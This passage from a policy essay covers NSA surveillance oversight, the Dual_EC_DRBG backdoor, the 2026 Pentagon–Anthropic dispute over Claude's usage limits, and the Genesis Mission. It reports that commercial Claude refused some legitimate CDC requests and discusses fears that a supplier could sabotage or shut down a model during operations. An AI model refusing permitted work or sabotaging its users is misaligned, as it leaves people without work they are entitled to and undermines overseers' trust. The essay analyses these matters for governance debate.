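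Getting court approval to collect the content of calls and messages was harder. In January 2007 the court accepted the government's legal theory for foreign targets but rejected it for domestic ones, for which it issued a separate order. The foreign phone numbers and addresses under collection fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and the paperwork proved unsustainable. Congress changed the law that August and again in 2008. The inspectors general noted that the 2008 act gave the government broader authority over international communications than the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged.

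So the law changed to fit the programme more than the reverse. The court's terms still mattered, because the NSA now had to answer for breaches to a judge instead of the office that had written its instructions. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009) records NSA violations of both the internet and the telephone orders.

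### The case for secrecy and internal review

The NSA had serious reasons for avoiding the court. After requesting an ordinary FISA order, its staff waited four to six weeks on average for data, and a suspect could change telephones in that time. Emergency requests took a day or more because several sets of lawyers had to approve them. Officials also appear to have feared that a public debate about amending FISA would show al-Qaeda what the agency could hear.

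Internal reviewers had advantages over judges because they knew the technology and could inspect the work as it happened. The NSA's lawyers rejected some proposed targets, and its inspector general issued 12 formal reports and found no evidence of intentional misuse. When Addington pointed out that the first order could be read to cover calls entirely within the United States, Hayden told him the NSA would not collect them.

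These reviewers had already accepted that the order was lawful, and checked only whether analysts followed it. The agency's lawyers and inspector general had reasoned that the NSA did not "acquire" a message until an analyst selected it, so the agency could first collect internet metadata in bulk. Goldsmith's office found that collection illegal. The people who understood the system best had interpreted their own powers broadly, and Hayden's restraint on domestic calls would have protected no one under a director who disagreed with him.

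It is also unclear whether the programme was useful enough to justify its secrecy. Hayden believed that it would almost certainly have identified two of the hijackers had it existed before the attacks. But the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that its information "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The FBI found that 1.2% of a sample of the tips it received from 2001 to 2004 had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. It found that none of the tips from wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006 had been useful, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*.

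Mueller reasonably declined to judge the programme by its percentage of hits, since one tip that stops an attack could justify thousands that lead nowhere. But hardly anyone was tracking its results. The CIA had no procedure for assessing the programme's usefulness, and it had cleared too many managers and too few of the analysts who might have used the information. FBI agents complained of tips without enough detail to act on. The inspectors general had difficulty finding officials who could name a specific success.

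### The Oversight Board

In June 2013 newspapers published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. It required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Judges had been renewing such orders about every 90 days since 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry.

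The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Congress had made the Board an independent agency in 2007, with five members, no more than three from one party, who serve six-year terms and can see classified material. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata* describes the programme as one that "lacks a viable legal foundation". The Board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It recommended ending the programme. Its two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, published dissents.

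The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records for nearly eight years, but it had heard only from the government, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal basis until August 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could hear from critics and publish its conclusions. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies. The Board's report contributed to that change, but it came after Edward Snowden's leak, for which he faces criminal charges.

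The Board had no members from 2008 to 2012. It lost its quorum again in 2017, when members hurried to finish a classified report on the CIA before two of them left, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Both gaps occurred because Presidents and the Senate were slow to fill vacancies. In January 2025 the White House asked all three Democratic members to resign (The Record, *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*), and then fired them.

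That left Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. With one member, the Board cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue work it has already approved, according to The Record. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals of two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The administration appealed, and in April 2026 Williams was still the only member.

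That month the Board released a report supporting Section 702, the part of the 2008 act that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden accused Williams of calling for more warrantless spying on Americans. A spokesperson replied that the Board was issuing staff reports under rules the full Board had adopted in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

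The report may be right about Section 702, which the full Board also judged valuable in 2023. But a majority that year wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and in 2026 the Board had no other member who could object.

### Making codes and breaking them

The NSA also protects American government communications, so it has to make strong codes as well as break foreign ones. The two jobs conflict because governments, companies and criminals around the world use much of the same encryption. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, is the best-documented example of this conflict. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys.

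In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved random number generators. The NSA had promoted it and supplied two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number, which means adding the point to itself that many times, is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible.

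The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. To produce output, it multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the digits of one coordinate of the resulting point. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and uses a coordinate of the result as the new secret.

Suppose someone chose the points so that they know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can see most of the coordinate of *sQ*, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing part, and multiply each candidate by *d*. The correct candidate gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which contains the generator's next secret. They can then predict everything the generator will produce afterwards from about 32 bytes of output.

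Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of doing it, and nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept a *d*. Outsiders could find the weakness because the standard was public, but they could not withdraw it. NIST left the standard in place for six more years. By law NIST consults the NSA on such standards, and it had relied on the agency's expertise.

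In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Snowden showed the NSA had written a weakness into a random number generator in a 2006 NIST standard. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and later removed it from the standard. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

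Others can also exploit such a weakness. The network equipment maker Juniper had used the generator with its own value of *Q*. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced that *Q* in 2012. The intruder could probably decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers, including American government agencies, believed was private.

Obama appointed a review group after Snowden's leaks, and it reported in December 2013. Its five members included a former acting director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism chief, who both understood the value of interception. The group advised him to move the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Pentagon. It also recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military organisation that conducts attacks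 on computer networks, and urged the government not to undermine encryption standards.

Obama had already decided to keep one officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command, because the command relied heavily on the agency's people and equipment. In 2016 the NSA went against the other proposal by merging its defensive branch with the directorate that intercepts communications. Its leaders argued that people who break into networks know best how to defend them. This is often true, but it does not settle whether the agency should exploit a flaw or help fix it. In 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate, still within the agency.

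The government has a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Several departments vote, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The risk of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017, when hackers published a tool the NSA had used for years to break into Windows computers. Criminals then used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a repair two months before the attack, but many users had not installed it. An AI model that found thousands of such flaws would make these decisions far more frequent, and the agency running the model would learn of each flaw before the other departments did.

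## The Pentagon as customer of AI companies: the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon gets its most capable AI models from private companies, which can set conditions on their use, whereas the NSA built most of its surveillance system itself and had no supplier that could restrict it. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions. When the company refused, the Pentagon tried to shut it out of all defence work. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

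### What the Pentagon had bought

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and that summer it signed agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

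Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in ways its ordinary customers may not, including for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to follow them. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. Pentagon staff and cloud companies tested each new model before anyone used it, without Anthropic's supervision, so the Pentagon was both the user and a large part of the reviewer.

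The behaviour Anthropic trains into Claude can also interfere with a customer's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly.

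### The January strategy

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal website meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first, and xAI and OpenAI agreed to supply their models. Talks about adding Claude had begun that autumn. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

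On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The memorandum also set the 30-day target for putting new commercial models into use. A board that met monthly would waive internal rules that slowed the work, unless a statute required them. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that may not do what its makers or users intend.

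He also named seven projects to set the pace. Three were for fighting, including AI agents that would help plan campaigns and carry out attacks. Two were for intelligence, and two, including GenAI.mil, were for office work. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public can see only part of what he ordered. The published part is still a fair guide to which uses would come first if the same department ran an AGI project.

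The effect of a clause allowing any lawful use depends on who decides what is lawful. In 2001, a single Justice Department lawyer judged the NSA's warrantless surveillance lawful, and the agency's own lawyers were not allowed to read his opinion. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use accepts the government's reading of the law, at least until a court hears a case.

### Two limits

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and March. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was "not written to address". An agency can lawfully collect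 many scattered facts about a person, and an AI system could assemble them into a detailed record for millions of people at once. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found his terms unacceptable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in practice. But Amodei was worried about surveillance that is still legal, not the already illegal kind Parnell referred to.

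Michael had a better objection to one part of the talks. He recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. No commander could rely on a weapon that might require a call to Anthropic before use. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

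A second incident added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the operation wrong. Anthropic did not act to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

### The threat to compel

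Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

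Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. A company that wilfully refuses a contract the President imposes under it commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Governments have mostly used the power to have their orders for goods already on sale filled first. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject such an order if the supplier does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale.

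Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude to the Pentagon without the two conditions. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and only a change to the contract. If it had also wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, Anthropic's case would have been stronger, because the government would have been ordering a product that did not exist. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has settled the question. A President who wanted a reluctant company to build AGI would face the same question, with more at stake.

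Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. That is not quite right, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But someone who feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude would be unlikely to order the company to prepare a new version for the armed forces.

### From a social media post to a formal finding

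On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out.

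About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

Agencies obeyed within days. The personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury ended its use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

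Michael gave the reasons for the designation afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and wrote that the company's contract terms and "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised its risk level. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

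On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. That same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued over both laws on 9 March, challenging Section 3252 of Title 10 in California and Section 4713 of Title 41 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

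Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, began with the statute. Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010, when it was worried about foreign parts and code in military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and given its reasons. She wrote that the law would put no real limit on the Secretary if a supplier became an adversary whenever it asked awkward questions or held out over terms.

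By the summer the government's lawyers had also dropped their most alarming claim, that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their case now rested on distrust of Anthropic, which they feared might secretly plant something in a future model, though they had no evidence that it had tried or planned to. Any supplier of complex software could do the same, and the Pentagon controlled which models it put into use.

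Lin also found procedural errors. Before using Section 3252, the Secretary must decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell the relevant committees of Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that no such measures were reasonably available, but his six letters to the committees were identical and discussed no alternatives.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without them. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei's statement,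 and Michael cited the press coverage as a reason in his memo. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before designating it a risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If officials had asked first, Anthropic could have explained that it had no back door into Claude.

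Government lawyers admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by declining to hire contractors who ignored it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

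### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Washington court had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the second designation. They said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they also weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an "active military conflict".

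The same judges upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. They decided the case under a differently worded law.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
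| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Katsas held that training Claude not to do certain tasks "manipulates" its design and operation. He read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon therefore did not endorse Hegseth's description of the company as disloyal.

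Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought training alone could constrain military operations, so it did not matter that Anthropic could not reach its models after delivery. Lin had asked whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had it, while Katsas asked whether Anthropic had already shaped what Claude would do. Katsas's question suits AI better because a builder has the most influence over a model before delivery.

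The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable alternative. In its view, checking the Pentagon's systems one by one for places where Claude's limits might cause trouble would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, and the law allowed him a "clean break". The Pentagon had skipped the notice that Section 4713 normally requires, but Katsas treated this as a harmless mistake because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed the Secretary's mind. That reasoning weakens the requirement a good deal, because the more firmly an official has already decided, the easier it becomes to excuse a missing notice.

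The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. He concluded that the company lost its place because it refused a contract term. The history partly supports him, since nothing happened to Anthropic until it refused. But Michael's memo lists hostile press coverage among the reasons for the designation, and those passages are hard to read as being only about a contract.

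### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

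The majority's reading is very broad. The *National Law Review* suggests that it could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or a developer that can send out updates. All training shapes what a model will do, so on this reading every AI company manipulates its product, even one that trains its model to obey every order. The law would then place almost no limit on which companies the Secretary could exclude, and in practice he would exclude those whose training he objected to.

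On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the panel or by all the court's active judges. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* adds that the company accuses the majority of extending a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents on notice. On 18 August, in a case that Lin relied on, the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon owed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

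Most of the outside briefs supported Anthropic. Its supporters included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, the former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a supporting brief in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same Pentagon work. The Clearinghouse's docket lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The number of briefs on each side is weak evidence of who is right in law, and many of the industry groups had their own contracts to protect. But the former service secretaries sided with Anthropic even though they had run the organisations that would depend on Claude.

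On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by then.

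Both rulings stand for now. Lin's order still blocks the designation under Section 3252, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own contracts under Section 4713, and it had set 30 September as the deadline for removing it. Michael said in June that the move away from Claude was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Even if Anthropic finally won, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it again.

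Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted more from the company. In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and the NSA reportedly began to use it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose Secretary had called Anthropic a danger to national security six weeks earlier.

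### Who should decide

The Pentagon's supporters appeal to democratic accountability. Voters choose the President, the Senate confirms the Secretary, and courts and Congress can hold both accountable, while Amodei is unelected. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepted that Anthropic may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. If every AI company wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to learn a different set for each product, and a change of management could change the rules.

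They also make an argument about reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. Warhead designers faced the same always/never dilemma. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control show that trained limits can stop legitimate work, which the Pentagon could not easily have learned in advance from a contract.

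Anthropic has no better claim than an elected government to decide how a country fights, but as the builder it may know better than anyone where the model fails. One of its two limits was a warning that the model was not fit for a particular job. A manufacturer that warned the Air Force not to fly an aircraft in icy conditions would not be claiming a veto over air operations. The Pentagon's complaint has more force against the limit on surveillance, which rests on a moral and political judgement about what the law ought to forbid.

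Neither argument justifies the punishment. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from a competitor, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Its lawyers say this would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. That is a real difficulty, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. An exclusion also affects companies outside the dispute. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

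Anthropic's usage restriction was never a strong safety check, because Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise, and the Pentagon could replace Claude within months. But the restriction did force officials to ask for what they wanted and defend the request in public.

Anthropic could refuse because most of its money came from elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The merged company that Aschenbrenner proposed would have only one main customer and could not have kept refusing for long. Anthropic could also go to court because the contract talks were not secret, and the government filed its whole record in public. In a classified AGI project, a builder with the same objection might have no court to hear it and no lawful way to tell the press.

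### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It published part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said the NSA and similar agencies would need a new agreement before using its models. It also planned to run the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters and to keep cleared staff involved.

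In an internal message that soon leaked, Amodei told his employees that these safeguards were "safety theater". That criticism is partly fair for the weapons clause, which forbids only what the Pentagon's own rules forbid, and only for as long as they do. The technical arrangement is more substantial, because if OpenAI runs the filters, it has more practical control over use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. It also has more ability to interrupt a military operation, the danger Michael warned about in Anthropic's case. Under Katsas's reading of Section 4713, Hegseth could already treat OpenAI as a supply chain risk.

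xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified systems in February, with no public exceptions. Google reached a classified agreement in April. Press reports said that it includes wording against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google reportedly also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the reports are right, the customer now has a say over the builder's refusals, and Google's wording expresses an intention that the company cannot enforce.

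All four companies were willing to support military operations, so their terms differ less than the publicity suggests. Only Anthropic insisted on limits that would still apply if the Pentagon changed its own policy.

### What Congress has written down

The remaining limits are mostly ones the executive branch sets for itself. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

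Congress has mostly asked for information. Its defence authorisation act of December 2024 requires annual reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved or used. It also makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The December 2025 act told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study how the armed forces might adopt and govern advanced AI, explicitly including AGI. The act included neither of Anthropic's limits. Senators have since introduced a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA.

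A statute would address the Pentagon's strongest objection, because elected lawmakers would set the limit instead of a company. It would bind every supplier equally, so a Secretary could not escape it by changing vendors. Courts could enforce it only if someone outside the programme learned that the Pentagon had broken it.

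## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force, 2025 to 2026

As of December 2026, the United States had no public programme to build AGI. The Energy Department was running a national AI project for science, and a White House task force had begun to supervise the companies that build the most capable models. A President who wanted a government AGI project could start from either.

### An AI project in the nuclear weapons department

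On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Secretary runs the mission, and the President's science adviser gives it general direction. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years, according to Argonne National Laboratory, one of the 17 national laboratories taking part.

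The Energy Department inherited the laboratories and bomb plants of the Atomic Energy Commission. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia still design warheads, and the department spends roughly half its budget on nuclear weapons and related work. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so the three laboratories assess ageing warheads largely by simulating them on supercomputers. The better simulations and automated experiments that Trump asked Genesis to provide would help the laboratories directly. A model that predicts how a metal behaves under extreme pressure is useful to both fusion researchers and warhead designers.

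Trump made national security one of the mission's stated purposes but gave little detail. He named its computing system the American Science and Security Platform and listed "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources it would draw on. His priority fields included advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, but not weapons. Outside researchers who use the platform must follow classification rules, which implies that it will hold both classified and open data. The first projects, announced on 22 July 2026, included some on national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

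The Secretary must report to the President every year on the platform's progress, its users, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies. Trump did not ask him to report on whether the models were safe, or to send the report to Congress.

### What companies supply and what the money has bought

Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build two AI supercomputers at Argonne, Solstice and Equinox. Both are still in the early stages of development, according to *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre, ALCF. Reflection AI, which makes models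 that anyone can download, is to provide models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

These companies own far more of their work than the wartime contractors did. Research teams usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the factories, the materials and the product.

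About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. Partners' contributions bring the total to about $7.5 billion, or 6% of the $122 billion that Berg and Ho estimated a Manhattan-scale project would spend in one year. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting its impact. The White House had requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million. Until Congress decides, the department is running on the previous year's funding, which expires on 11 December.

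Gil has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Much of the agencies' $5 billion presumably came from existing research budgets, so the dispute is partly over what counts as a diversion.

The department has mostly delivered grants. It received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 297 projects, the last 18 of them on 8 October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). That day's twelve second-phase awards totaled $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026) and averaged about $13 million, far less than a leading company spends on training one model. The department has also unveiled the platform and prepared hundreds of datasets for AI. In October it released free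 guidance for AI coding tools, which covers the safety and monitoring of AI agents (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research*, 2026). Most of the projects are too new to have produced scientific results.

### Whether Genesis trains frontier models

Based on public evidence, Genesis does not train frontier models (the most capable general models of the day). Trump's order calls for foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for specific scientific fields. A private company, Arcee AI, is building the first, Genesis-Science-1. According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee secures the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model, while government scientists supply reviewed material, choose the research tasks and check the results.

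The scientists will judge whether the model can take a computing job from plan to finished report, recover when a tool fails, and keep a record that other researchers can inspect. Arcee's largest earlier model had 400 billion parameters, according to Argonne National Laboratory, so the company has experience building large models but is not a rival to OpenAI or Google.

The department also plans to publish the weights. It has invited companies and universities to contribute data and adapt the model to their own fields, with new rounds about every three months (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). A Chinese laboratory could download the result, which Aschenbrenner wanted a government project mainly to prevent.

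The hardware is also too small for an AGI project. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Solstice would hold 100,000 Blackwell processors. Even if each matched three of the older H100s, Solstice would have about 1% of the 27 million H100 equivalents that Berg and Ho thought a national project might gather.

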